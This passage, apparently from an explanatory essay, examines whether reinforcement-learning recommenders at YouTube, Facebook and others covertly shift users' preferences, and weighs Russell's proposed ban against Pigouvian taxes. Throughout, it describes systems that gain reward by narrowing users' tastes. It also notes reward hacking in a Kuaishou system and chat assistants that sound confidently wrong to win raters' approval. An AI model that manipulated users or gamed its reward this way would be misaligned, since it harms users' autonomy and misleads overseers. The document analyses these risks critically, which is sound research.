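# Manipulation of human preferences by optimising systems: why the harm is hard to measure and price, and what follows for reinforcement learning on people

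## How recommenders and reinforcement learning work, and what it means to change a preference

A recommender system is software that chooses which items (videos, posts, products) each user of a service sees, and in what order. Companies mostly train these systems to raise engagement, which is user activity the service can measure, such as clicks, watch time, likes and return visits. Because engagement depends on how users respond to items, a system can raise it either by finding items that suit a user better or by changing the user so that the available items suit them better. Three questions remain open: whether trained systems do change people, how much harm results, and what engineers or regulators could do about it. These questions draw on machine learning, economics and philosophy, and people on different sides of the dispute use "preference" and "manipulation" to mean different things.

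### Choosing the next clip

Suppose Ruth has just finished a video on baking bread, and a video service must choose what to show her next. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), which describes ranking at YouTube, divides a large video recommender into four stages. Candidate generation cuts a huge catalogue down to a short list. A scoring model then predicts several of Ruth's responses to each candidate, such as the chance that she clicks and the minutes she would watch after clicking. Ranking combines these predictions into a single number per video and sorts the videos by it. Re-ranking makes final adjustments, such as limiting the number of bread videos on the page.

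The service shows the result and records which video Ruth picks, how long she stays with it, and whether she likes it, dismisses it or closes the app. Engineers retrain the models on data that includes this record, so what she does tonight affects the predictions they make tomorrow. *Learned Cross-Task Relationships in Multi-Task Models* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that YouTube users generate billions of training examples a day and that each model learns from several weeks of them.

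Much of the company's judgement about what counts as a good outcome enters at the ranking stage. A common recipe is a weighted sum,

score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ,

where each s is a predicted response and each w is a weight that engineers set and tune. Raise the weight on watch time and long videos climb everyone's page, though no prediction about anyone has changed. Wu and colleagues reported in 2024 that most deployed systems, including those of Meta, Pinterest and the Chinese video company Kuaishou, combined their predictions by some hand-designed formula.

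### Three ways to train the same recommender

Supervised learning is the simplest method. The model learns from logged cases, each recording a user, a video and whether the user clicked, to predict how users will respond. Training improves only the accuracy of these predictions, and a separate formula uses them to choose which videos to show. A known weakness is that the log contains responses only to videos that earlier versions of the system chose to show.

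A bandit, named after the slot machine, learns by trial and error. It sometimes shows Ruth a video she may or may not like, receives a numerical reward if she watches, and shifts towards the videos that earn rewards. It is myopic, meaning that it considers only the immediate reward. *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval* (Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues, 2026) describes the bandit as the one-step case of reinforcement learning and states that it assumes the system's earlier choices do not affect the situation in which it next chooses. The mathematics therefore treats Ruth, each time she returns, as unaffected by what the recommender showed her before.

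Full reinforcement learning (RL) drops that assumption. The *state* is what the system has on Ruth at this moment, in practice a summary of her viewing history. The *action* is the video it shows. The *reward* is a number computed from her response; in the music feed that Matveev and colleagues study, a like earns 1 and listening to a whole track earns a further 0.1. The *policy* is the rule that gives, for each state, the probability of each action. After every action the state changes, partly because of the action, and the system chooses again. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, and a *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less:

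R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Matveev and colleagues set γ at 0.9, so a reward ten tracks ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the problem reduces to a bandit.

An invented example shows what the extra terms do. Suppose the reward is minutes watched, and a recommender can show Ruth one of two videos. A celebrity quarrel would hold her for 6 minutes, after which she would close the app. The first part of a serial would hold her for 4 minutes, and then for 3 minutes at each of the next three steps. A bandit compares only the immediate rewards, 6 and 4, and picks the quarrel. With γ at 0.9, the serial is worth 4 + 2.7 + 2.43 + 2.19, or about 11.3, so RL picks the serial. (It does so whenever γ is above roughly 0.42.) The sum doesn't include why Ruth stays. She may think the serial is good, or she may feel she ought to finish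 it because she has already put the time in. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) uses that sunk-cost trap as its example of how a recommender could raise engagement by exploiting a known bias.

The possibility that actions change the user is also the practical reason for choosing RL. *Horizon* (Gauci, Conti and colleagues, 2018) describes Facebook's RL platform, which includes a tool that screens proposed problems before training. One check looks for a feature of the state that the system's actions affect and that predicts reward. If there is none, a bandit is enough. So when the state describes a person, a problem qualifies for RL only if the system's actions change something about the person, or at least about the person's record, that predicts later reward. That feature may be innocuous, such as the number of notifications the person has received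 that day.

### What companies have deployed

Facebook once filtered push notifications using a weighted sum of supervised forecasts. Gauci and colleagues found that this score missed value that appeared long after the decision to send, and they replaced it, for certain types of notification, with deep RL (RL that uses a neural network). The network estimates the long-run value of sending and of dropping each notification, and the system sends it if the difference is large enough. The policy is rewarded for interactions and activity on Facebook and penalised for each notification sent. In a live test, the new policy matched the old system at first, then outperformed it as it retrained daily on data it had generated.

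YouTube's case was harder because the action is one video out of millions. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, trained a policy with REINFORCE, a method that makes an action more probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. The policy had to learn from logs produced by other recommenders, so they reweighted the records. If the new policy would show a video with probability 0.02 and the old ones showed it with probability 0.01, the record counts double. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reports that the policy was one of several systems that proposed candidate videos, which a separate model then ranked, and that its rewards reached 4 to 10 hours ahead. It also reports that a further correction, for showing several videos at once, raised watch time by 0.85 per cent, but that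 the experiments did not isolate whether planning over many steps contributed.

RL has since moved closer to the page that users see. YouTube used to rank videos with a heuristic formula tuned by automated search. Wu and colleagues replaced it with a learned ranking function, first for the suggestions beside the playing video and later on the Home and Shorts pages. The new function estimates how much future reward a click on a given video adds, compared with the user leaving the page. The first version beat the old formula by 0.21 per cent on a measure of long-term satisfaction, and a better model of clicking added 0.66 per cent. Zhang and colleagues describe a system, as of September 2026, in which a large supervised model predicts clicks, saves and dismissals, and an RL policy uses those predictions as part of its state, both for notifications and for ranking the Homepage. Adding ten predictions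 about how responses occur together cut the number of notifications by 7.21 per cent and opt-outs by 1.05 per cent, while daily active users rose by 0.17 per cent. This suggests that more optimisation need not mean more notifications, at least where people can switch them off.

Kuaishou uses a different system, a model that generates recommendations much as a language model generates text (*OneRec Technical Report*, 2025). The model produces 512 candidate videos for each user in a sample, and a second model, trained on records of clicks, likes and viewing, scores them to supply the reward. Matveev and colleagues conclude that this kind of RL brings the recommender into line with the scoring model and does not optimise long-term reward. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) explains that relying on a scoring model alone invites reward hacking, in which a system raises the score without improving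 what the score is meant to measure. The successor system therefore uses real users' responses as reward, and time spent in the app went up.

A company can also optimise for users' later behaviour by changing what its models predict. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test at Pinterest, with about 12 million users in each group, of a ranking model also trained to predict whether people return to images they have saved. Clicks on these return visits rose by 0.95 to 1.42 per cent.

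RL on people therefore already runs on some of the busiest pages on the internet. It is not yet the norm. Matveev and colleagues still describe recommenders as typically optimised for immediate feedback, and Rawat finds few well-documented deployments. The time horizons that companies have published range from hours to some weeks, shorter than the year or more over which a taste might drift. These short horizons are only partly reassuring, because Carroll and colleagues point out that engineers retrain and retune even supervised systems. If engineers keep the versions that earn most, this outer loop may push towards long-term influence on users, even though no single model was trained for it.

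Developers also use RL to train chat assistants. They first train a language model to imitate text, then apply RL from human feedback. People judge replies, a reward model learns to predict their approval, and RL adjusts the assistant to raise the predicted approval. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is the reply. Carroll and colleagues observe that, without constraints, this training reinforces whatever wins approval. They suggest this may be one reason assistants sound authoritative when wrong, since a confident tone may sway the people judging.

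### Behaviour, belief, preference and meta-preference

Recommenders infer what Ruth wants from what she does. Economists call preferences inferred this way revealed preferences, and contrast them with stated preferences, which people report when asked. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) criticise both, because people do not always choose what they want, may not report it honestly, and answer differently when the wording changes. They define a preference broadly, as any mental process, deliberate or automatic, that gives rise to liking or disliking. A belief, by contrast, is about how the world is.

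Each of these can change in Ruth while the others stay the same. Her behaviour changes when the service turns on autoplay and she watches more, though her tastes and opinions are the same. Her beliefs change when she learns that the presenter of her baking channel buys his loaves from a shop, but she enjoys the channel as much as before and keeps watching. Her preference changes when, after a winter of one-minute clips, a twenty-minute video bores her, though she still plays one every Sunday because she cooks from it. Her meta-preference, a preference about her own preferences, changes when she starts to wish she didn't enjoy celebrity quarrels, though she still does.

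Only the autoplay episode would leave a trace in the service's log. Even when the log does show a change, such as a rise in bread videos, the cause might be a new taste, a new belief about health or a new default setting. An analyst has to infer a preference shift, in the strict sense of a change in what a person wants. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result showing that, without some prior assumptions about values, an observer cannot infer both an agent's preferences and how rationally it pursues them.

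Meta-preferences can also concern how a taste arises. Ruth might be glad to learn to love opera through an evening course but object to being made to love it through subliminal messages. Franklin and colleagues treat these "preference-change preferences" as a separate category because a person can approve of the result without approving of the method.

In practice behaviour and preference feed each other. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, put one version of this into a small model. Ruth's tastes and each video are arrows of length one, p and q, in a space whose dimensions stand for features such as genre. Her liking for a video is the inner product p·q, which runs from −1 to 1. After she watches it, her tastes become

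p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length one,

where η sets how impressionable she is. Content she likes draws her closer, and content she dislikes pushes her away. With η at 0.1 and an initial liking of 0.5, showing her the same video over and over takes her liking to 0.83 after ten viewings and 0.97 after twenty. Maximising her ratings is almost trivial here, because any item she mildly likes will do if the system repeats it. No planning is needed to shift a preference in this model, and a high final rating is poor evidence that the recommender found what she wanted at the start. Real users also get bored, as Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge, and boredom pulls the other way.

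### When influence counts as manipulation

Almost any recommender influences its users, so manipulation must mean more than influence. Carroll and colleagues sort existing definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentive, intent, covertness and harm.

An incentive exists when influencing the person would raise the reward that the system receives in training. In the example of the serial, RL has an incentive to turn Ruth into someone who finishes serials. The computer scientist Stuart Russell bases his case against fixed objectives on such incentives. A system may still fail to act on an incentive because it lacks data or capacity. A system has intent if it acts on the incentive reliably enough that it can be understood as planning around the effect. Carroll and colleagues make no claim here about minds or moral status, and they hold designers responsible throughout. One proposed test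 for intent is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts, but researchers have not agreed on a measure. If intent were not required, a system that once showed a harmful video while exploring at random could count as a manipulator.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. It is hard to say which kind of ignorance should count. Ruth, for example, may know that a recommender picks her videos but not what its engineers trained it to maximise. Judging whether the system harmed her requires comparing how she fared with how she would have fared otherwise, which could be with a feed in date order, a random feed, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. The answer can depend on which alternative we choose, and that choice is partly a value judgement.

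Manipulation differs from persuasion and coercion mainly in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call it persuasion if Ruth knows that someone is trying to change her mind and goes along with it, and coercion if she knows but does not agree. They class deception as one form of manipulation, but manipulation can also use true statements, as when someone lists recent plane crashes to keep a person off a flight. An incentive to change people's beliefs is not enough to make a system manipulative. An RL system that orders mathematics exercises has an incentive to change what its students believe, and would be useless if it didn't, but the students can know this and want it. Tastes also change without any such system, because people tire of things, make friends and grow older, so a difference between Ruth's tastes in January and in June does not by itself establish influence, let alone manipulation.

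For trained systems, manipulation can be defined without settling whether the system has intent. It is influence that the system has an incentive to exert, that works covertly or bypasses the person's judgement, and that may harm the person. Some researchers instead count any intentional influence as manipulative, whether or not it does harm. Their definition is easier to apply, but it would classify a mathematics tutor's teaching as manipulation.

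Economists sort harms by who bears them. An externality is a harm to people outside a transaction that the price doesn't reflect. If Ruth's feed makes her hostile to her neighbours, for example, they are harmed even though they never used the service. An internality is a harm that she does to her later self and ignores when she chooses, as when she watches one more clip at midnight. Franklin and colleagues call preference change an externality of behaviour change, using "externality" loosely to mean a side effect. In the stricter usage, a change that leaves only Ruth worse off is an internality, but economists devised the Pigouvian tax, a charge equal to the harm from one more unit of an activity, for externalities.

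## The case against fixed-objective reinforcement learning on people

The best-known case for keeping reinforcement learning away from people comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the standard AI textbook. He made it in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book for general readers, and has repeated it since. He considers recommenders the clearest current example of a mistake he sees throughout the field of AI.

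### The standard model and the user's mind

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the mistake to how AI defines intelligence. In what he calls the standard model, a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives, which people specify. Reinforcement learning follows this model, with reward as the objective. Control engineers do the same when they minimise a cost function, as do economists when they maximise welfare. Russell thinks the definition is reasonable for humans, who have goals of their own, but safe for machines only if the specified objective leaves out nothing that matters. He sees very little chance of that outside puzzles and board games.

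In *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, Stuart Russell says that two of the most popular kinds of RL agent contain no representation of their objective. The reward signal shapes the agent during training, and nothing inside the agent could detect that the reward was the wrong one.

The step from there to manipulation depends on what "environment" covers. In RL it means everything outside the agent that the agent's actions can affect. A warehouse robot earns its reward by moving boxes, but a recommender has only the person at the screen to act on. The algorithm therefore "learns how to modify the state of its environment", which in this case is the user's mind. That line is from *Human Compatible*, and Ashton and Franklin (2022) took it as their starting point in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*. The algorithm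 can modify a mind without having any concept of one. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Russell explained that for such an algorithm a person is just a click history, perhaps the last thousand items with a record of which ones she clicked.

Russell's chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* also claims that these algorithms learn to make people's clicks more predictable. If Ruth likes bread, opera, cycling and local politics, the service cannot tell which she is in the mood for on a given evening, and many of its guesses fail. If she cared only about bread, nearly every guess would succeed. The New Statesman reported that Russell tied predictability to extreme preferences in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures. He also suspects recommenders of feeding political polarisation, which several researchers dispute. But the argument about predictability doesn't depend on politics, because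 Ruth would be as easy to predict if she watched only bread videos as if she held extreme political opinions.

Russell has been candid about the evidence. On the World Economic Forum podcast he said that the decisive data sit inside the companies, that what outsiders can analyse is suggestive but not conclusive, and that his claim about what the algorithms have learned holds "at least according to the mathematical models that we built". (A Berkeley team that included him has since found the effect in simulations, as the University of California institute CITRIS describes.)

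### When it pays to change a person

A small example shows what such a model has to contain. A user with broad tastes clicks on 50 per cent of the items that suit her present tastes, while a user with narrow tastes clicks on 80 per cent. The recommender can also show a broad user a "shifting" item. She clicks on it only 30 per cent of the time, but it turns her into a narrow user with probability 0.2. A narrow user stays narrow, and each click earns a reward of 1.

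With discount factor γ, serving a broad user's present tastes for ever is worth

Serve = 0.5 + 0.5γ + 0.5γ² + … = 0.5 / (1 − γ),

and a user who is already narrow is worth

Narrow = 0.8 / (1 − γ).

The alternative is to show shifting items until she changes and then to serve her new tastes. After each shifting item she is narrow with probability 0.2, and otherwise the recommender is back where it started:

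Shift = 0.3 + γ(0.2 × Narrow + 0.8 × Shift),

which rearranges to

Shift = (0.3 + 0.2γ × Narrow) / (1 − 0.8γ).

At γ = 0 serving wins by 0.5 to 0.3. At γ = 0.9, Serve is 5 and Narrow is 8, so Shift is (0.3 + 1.44) / 0.28, or about 6.2, and shifting wins. To find the point where the two are equal, set Shift equal to Serve and multiply both sides by (1 − γ)(1 − 0.8γ):

0.3 − 0.14γ = 0.5 − 0.4γ, so γ = 0.2 / 0.26 ≈ 0.77.

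Each shifting item loses 0.2 clicks now and gives a one-in-five chance of 0.3 extra clicks at every later step. Whether this is worthwhile for the recommender depends on how much future clicks count. It takes five steps on average to change the user, and after ten steps about nine users in ten are narrow. In the company's log, the click rate would dip below 0.5 and then climb to 0.8, much as it would if the recommender had explored for a while and then found out what she liked.

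The result depends on how fast tastes move. If a shifting item works with probability 0.02 instead of 0.2, the switching point rises to about 0.97, so a system with γ = 0.9 does not shift her tastes. Tastes probably change slowly compared with the pace of a feed, so the short horizons that companies have published matter a good deal.

A system can also change a user's preferences without having an incentive to change them. If the broad user in the example clicks the shifting item 60 per cent of the time, perhaps because it is lurid, a myopic system (γ = 0) will also show it, since 0.6 exceeds 0.5. She still becomes narrow, although the system gains nothing from the change.

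### What Russell would forbid

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Russell opposed a ban on AI research. He also thought it was too early to require developers by law to follow his design principles, because nobody yet had the tools to comply. He made two more specific suggestions for recommenders.

One was to test recommenders before release, roughly as regulators test drugs. Social scientists would run controlled trials on groups of users and check whether the users' views became more extreme or their acceptance of violence rose. A company whose system failed could not sell it. Russell, Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg had already called for drug-style trials of algorithms in *Wired* in 2019.

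The other was a rule against using reinforcement learning (RL) in content recommendation. He said a supervised system could still do harm by narrowing people's range of interests, but it does not seem to push the centre of those interests in a chosen direction, as he believes RL does. He called this a very simple rule that others could refine, and offered it as an example of what a regulator could tell a company that had failed the test and wanted to know what to fix.

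To test a system, a regulator needs a measure of harm, though only one good enough to tell a pass from a fail, whereas to enforce a rule about method, once adopted, it needs only access to the company's training code. The proposal to test is also in some tension with what Russell said in a debate with the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Future of Life Institute's *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations* (2020). He recalled that Intel had tested its Pentium chip on billions of multiplications and still missed a fault in the multiplier. He was talking about machines far more capable than recommenders, but a month-long trial would also have trouble detecting a drift in taste that takes a year, and the rule about method is most attractive in such cases.

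As Russell worded it, the rule would cover YouTube's RL-trained recommenders but not chat assistants, which are not content recommenders. The same reasoning might still apply to chat assistants, because developers train them on human approval.

### The argument in steps

Russell made his remarks to different audiences over several years. They form a three-step argument when put in order and extended to the question of a tax.

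1. *The learner gains from shifting preferences.* People's tastes are part of what a recommender's actions change, some changes raise later reward, and RL favours policies that collect later reward. Do trained systems actually find this gain? Simulations and experiments with language models bear on that. How far real people then move is a separate question, for field experiments.
2. *Nobody can measure the harm well enough to put it in the reward or to tax it.* Whether the harm can be measured and given a price decides this step.
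3. *So regulators should restrict the training method and not the outcome.* This follows only if no better objective is available. If a system can learn from people without gaining from changing them, a ban on the method forbids too much.

Russell's argument for the second step covers only objectives. It extends naturally to taxes, because a regulator who knew the money value of the harm could give that figure to the engineers, who could subtract it from the reward. His proposal is less strict than the third step, since the trials he wants would assess outcomes.

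The comparison with pollution does not by itself give a reason to prefer a restriction to a price, so that preference rests on the second step of the argument. In the debate with Pinker, Russell borrowed the inventor Danny Hillis's idea of viewing the fossil-fuel industry as if it were an AI system. On this view, the industry maximises a badly chosen objective, something like a discounted stream of quarterly profits, ignores externalities, and has outwitted everyone who tried to stop it. Pinker offered the simpler explanation that people like energy, fossil fuels are convenient, and nobody has had to pay for the damage. If Pinker is right, the obvious remedy is to put a price on the damage. Tristan Harris, a campaigner against the attention economy, draws that conclusion for technology companies. In testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, recorded on openparliament.ca, he likened firms that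 maximise engagement to coal burners and wanted to make their business model more expensive, so that they pay for the polarisation, loneliness and disinformation they cause.

### Why an incomplete objective ends in loss

Russell's claim that omissions are dangerous has a mathematical counterpart. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) consider a person who cares about L features of the world ("attributes") and always prefers more of each. She gives a machine an objective that includes only J of them, with J smaller than L. The machine can move the world to any physically possible state, and it maximises the objective. They assume nothing about how it does this.

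The main theorem needs two further conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or worse for the person than any given level of utility. (Formally, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact for every u.) Scarce resources and diminishing returns are enough to satisfy this condition, under some technical assumptions. Second, at least one attribute that the objective leaves out must be able to fall a long way.

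Under these conditions, if the neglected attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually take the person below any given level of utility, however low, whichever J attributes she mentioned. The first condition bounds the set of feasible states in which she is still at or above that level, so the objective has a maximum on that set. From the state where it reaches that maximum, the machine can take a little more from the neglected attribute and put it into a mentioned one. This raises the objective, which has no term for the loss. The objective's true maximum must therefore lie outside the set, and a machine that keeps increasing the objective will leave the set. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. If the first condition fails, some incomplete objectives leave the person at or above a fixed level of utility again and again, however long the machine runs.

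Their example is a recommender with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100, a limit that represents finite attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. The starting values below are invented, and no attribute can fall below zero.

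| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, but utility rises to 20 and then falls below where it began. Someone who watches only the objective cannot tell whether utility is rising or falling.

In the Future of Life Institute debate, Pinker objected that no sane engineer gives a machine a single goal; even a car has brakes and a muffler as well as an engine. Russell replied that many goals still add up to one ranking of possible futures, and that even a list of a thousand would leave out things nobody thought to mention, such as the colour of the sky. The theorem supports Russell because it holds for any J smaller than L. But it doesn't establish how soon the loss begins, and real engineers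 stop well before the limit, so with a long enough list they might stop before any loss occurs.

Regular revision helps because an incomplete objective can still be right for a while. In a second version of the model, the person inspects the world at fixed intervals and may rewrite the objective or switch the machine off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that her objective should include the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, meaning the utility she gains per unit of resource spent. In the table, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start that is 0.5 for revenue and quality and about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the designers were right to choose revenue and quality. Midway, all four attributes tie at 0.1, and she should switch the machine off. Close enough to any given state, raising a well-chosen objective is guaranteed to raise utility, so by revising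 the objective as the state changes she can keep improving until too many attributes tie for the highest sensitivity.

The guarantee holds only under certain conditions. The machine must be efficient, lowering an attribute left out of the objective only when this raises one that is included. Without that assumption, her safest choice in the worst case is to switch the machine off at once. The machine must also change the world slowly compared with how often she checks. She must be able to see which attributes currently matter most, including those nobody can measure well, and must keep the power to rewrite the objective.

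Something like this revision does happen. Russell told Pinker about an exchange with Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, who had said that only someone extremely stupid would deploy a powerful system worldwide with an incorrect objective. When Russell asked about click-through, LeCun answered that Facebook had dropped it years earlier because it was the incorrect objective. The answer is an admission, as Russell presents it, but it is also an example of people noticing a bad proxy and replacing it.

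### Fixed, reinforcement or human-facing

The phrase "fixed-objective reinforcement learning on people" contains three possible culprits, and the theorem and the click example point to different ones.

The theorem is about *fixed* objectives. The optimiser could be an RL agent, a supervised ranker with hand-tuned weights or a newspaper editor under orders to raise sales, and the attributes could be fish stocks. If the theorem were the only argument, regulators should require companies to review their objectives often, and banning RL would not address the problem.

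Revising the objective does little in the click example. If the company replaces clicks with star ratings, and narrow users also give more stars, the system is still rewarded for making people narrow. The deeper difficulty is that a recommender that changes preferences also changes the standard by which users judge the results. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the machine changes the world but the person's utility function stays the same. Russell said on the World Economic Forum podcast that users whom a feed has turned into extremists do not resent it, because they now think their new views are correct and their old ones deluded. If companies revise their objectives by asking users how satisfied they are, the answers will come from people the system has already changed. Russell's own alternative is an "assistance game", in which the machine is uncertain about what people want and learns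 it from their behaviour, but he concedes in *If We Succeed* that even such a machine might gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

In the click example, the incentive to shift the user comes from the weight that RL can put on later rewards, and it disappears when the discount factor γ is below 0.77. "Reinforcement learning" is therefore a poor description of what regulators should restrict. A ban on all RL would cover bandits, which learn by reinforcement but have γ = 0 and so have no incentive to change anyone. It would also miss some systems that do have this incentive, such as rankers like Pinterest's, which use supervised forecasts of return visits to bring later rewards into today's choice without any RL. A cap on how far ahead a system's rewards may reach would fit the example better, although neither measure would stop a lurid item that wins on immediate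 clicks.

The remaining term is *human-facing*. A chess program also plans many moves ahead towards a fixed objective, but nobody objects, because it acts on pieces rather than people. Interconnects' *Reward is not enough*, an essay by the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert, comes closest to basing the case on people. Lambert criticises the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of RL, which holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. He accepts that a function capturing a person's goals may exist, but doubts that anyone should look for it, because there are infinitely many candidates and because the function may keep changing, in which case any version we find will already be out of date.

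The problem gets worse with many users, because one number for a whole platform has to determine how much Ruth's wishes count against her neighbour's. When goals conflict, there is usually no single best outcome, only a range of outcomes in which nobody can gain on one goal without losing on another, and Lambert does not want an app to choose among them. The theorem recommends revising the objective regularly, but Lambert calls it paternalistic for companies to keep changing it without telling users, and would let people state their own goals. He concludes that some problems may be better left unoptimised.

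This conclusion is more radical than either piece of mathematics supports. It would apply to supervised rankers as much as to RL, and it would hold even if the harm were small, because part of the objection is to who decides. It also has a drawback that Lambert doesn't consider. In the four-attribute example, the theorem gives the designers a reason to stop at 20, but a service that never optimised would stay at 16.

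## The case for taxing the harm as pollution is taxed

A company can keep maximising engagement and still do less harm if the harm costs it money. A Pigouvian tax, named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, is meant to work this way. Its rate is set by the marginal damage, which is the monetary value of the harm from one extra unit of the activity.

### How the tax works on a factory

Suppose a factory emits 100 tonnes of soot a year, and each tonne does $30 of damage to people who live nearby. The owner could cut the soot in several ways.

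| Measure | Tonnes removed | Cost per tonne |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaner fuel | 40 | $10 |
| Filter | 30 | $25 |
| New furnace | 30 | $80 |

Without a tax, she has no reason to do any of this. With a tax of $30 a tonne, carrying on as before would cost her $3,000. She does better to spend $1,150 on the cleaner fuel and the filter and pay $900 in tax on the last 30 tonnes, which cuts the damage from $3,000 to $900. She keeps the old furnace, because replacing it would cost $80 for each tonne avoided and save her only $30 in tax. Society would lose from replacing it too, since each $80 would prevent only $30 of damage.

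To set the tax, the government had to know the damage per tonne, but nothing about fuel, filters or furnaces. A second factory's cheapest way of removing soot costs $50 a tonne, so its owner pays the tax and goes on emitting. Together the two factories have removed 70 tonnes for $1,150. A rule ordering each to remove 35 tonnes would remove the same amount for $2,100, because the second factory's share would cost $1,750.

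A good result depends on setting the right rate. At $20 a tonne the first owner would not buy the filter, while at $100 she would replace the furnace, spending $2,400 to prevent $900 of damage.

### From coal to engagement

Tristan Harris's comparison of engagement businesses with coal starts with scale. In testimony recorded on openparliament.ca, he said that YouTube wants ever more users, uploads and viewing, and could never hire enough people to monitor the result. He wanted lawmakers to make its business model more expensive and to hold the company responsible for what it recommends.

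The factory example adds a reason that Harris did not give. The people who know the cheapest way to reduce the harm work inside the company. They might lower one weight in the ranking formula, shorten the horizon of a reinforcement-learning policy, send fewer notifications or switch off autoplay, and an outsider can't easily tell which of these would take the least away from users. A price would also affect decisions that no rule covers, including the engineers' habit of keeping whichever version earns most. In the terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, the price would put a neglected attribute back into the objective.

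The earlier click example shows how this could work. A recommender with a discount factor of 0.9 earned about 6.2 clicks, in present value, by narrowing a user's tastes, and 5 by serving the tastes she had. Suppose the company must pay a charge c, measured in clicks, each time it shows an item that tends to narrow her. Then

Shift = (0.3 − c + 1.44) / 0.28,

which equals 5 when c = 0.34. Above that, narrowing her loses money, and nobody has had to forbid a training method.

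A tax on every click would not change which strategy the system learns here. At 50 per cent, narrowing her is worth 3.1 and the harmless strategy 2.5. Narrowing her is worth more at any rate below 100 per cent. So a tax changes what a system learns to do only if it falls more heavily on the harmful strategy than on the harmless one, and the proposals differ a good deal in how far they do this.

They also differ on whether harm to the user herself, an internality, should count. Belgroun, Michel and Gandon (2025), in *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time*, include it by describing a market in which platforms supply attention and advertisers buy it. The user is then outside the transaction, like the neighbours of a polluting factory, so damage to her sleep or self-control counts as an externality.

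### Advertising revenue

Money is the easiest thing to measure, since a platform can report its advertising revenue and pay a share of it as tax. The economist Paul Romer proposed a tax on revenue from targeted advertisements, and in 2024 the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson called for one on digital advertising. Belgroun and colleagues explain that Acemoglu and Johnson want to push companies towards other ways of earning money, such as subscriptions, that don't depend on keeping people hooked.

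Suppose a service could earn $100 million a year from advertising or $85 million from subscriptions. A 10 per cent tax on advertising income leaves it $90 million, so it keeps advertising. A 20 per cent tax leaves it $80 million, so it switches to subscriptions. Until it switches, its ranking probably won't change because, as in the click example, the ranking that earned most before a proportional tax still earns most after it. After it switches, an extra hour of viewing brings in no extra advertising income, but the company still wants subscribers who would miss the service if they cancelled.

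Platforms that pay the tax may pass some or all of it on to advertisers by raising their prices. How the burden is split depends on how readily each side would cut back its trade with the other. This fits the purpose of a Pigouvian tax, which here is partly to make attention more expensive.

### Likes and shares

The most developed proposal puts the tax closer to the algorithm. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, *Journal of Public Economics*, 2026) models a platform that ranks news by popularity and has to decide how much a like or a share should count.

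In the model, many people want to know something uncertain, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Their initial opinions form a bell curve around the truth, and so do the articles on offer. A user can see which side an article takes before she clicks, but not how extreme it is. Most users prefer their own side, and everyone is more likely to click on articles near the top. After clicking, a user may "highlight" the article, meaning that she likes or shares it. She does so only if it lies within half a standard deviation of her own opinion and she is an active user. In the simplest version, the chance that she is active is

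1 − exp(−z²/2),

where z is the distance of her opinion from the centre, in standard deviations. That is zero for someone exactly in the middle, 39 per cent at z = 1 and 86 per cent at z = 2. Germano and colleagues base this assumption on studies of Facebook, where people with extreme views share far more than their portion of political news.

The platform adds 1 to an article's popularity for a click and 1 + w for a click with a highlight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a moderate article and an extreme one have 100 clicks each, and that the moderate one has 5 highlights and the extreme one 20. At w = 0 they tie. At w = 10 they score 150 and 300, so the extreme article rises up the page, where people who never share anything click on it too. Over many rounds, the clicks that go to articles at position y become proportional to

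(1 + w·m(y))·f(y),

where m(y) is the number of highlights such an article attracts per click and f(y) is how common such articles are. With w at zero, clicks follow the bell curve of articles and centre on the truth. As w grows, they gather in two humps on either side of it.

Raising w therefore increases engagement, because more articles reach people who are eager to highlight them. It also increases misinformation, defined as the average distance between the truth and what people click on, and polarisation, the gap between what the two sides read. In simulations, moving w from 0 to 100 raised misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8. A platform that cares only about engagement would set w as high as it could, whereas a society that cares only about limiting misinformation and polarisation would set it near zero.

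The proposed tax charges the platform t for every highlight, so that it maximises

engagement(w) − t × highlights(w).

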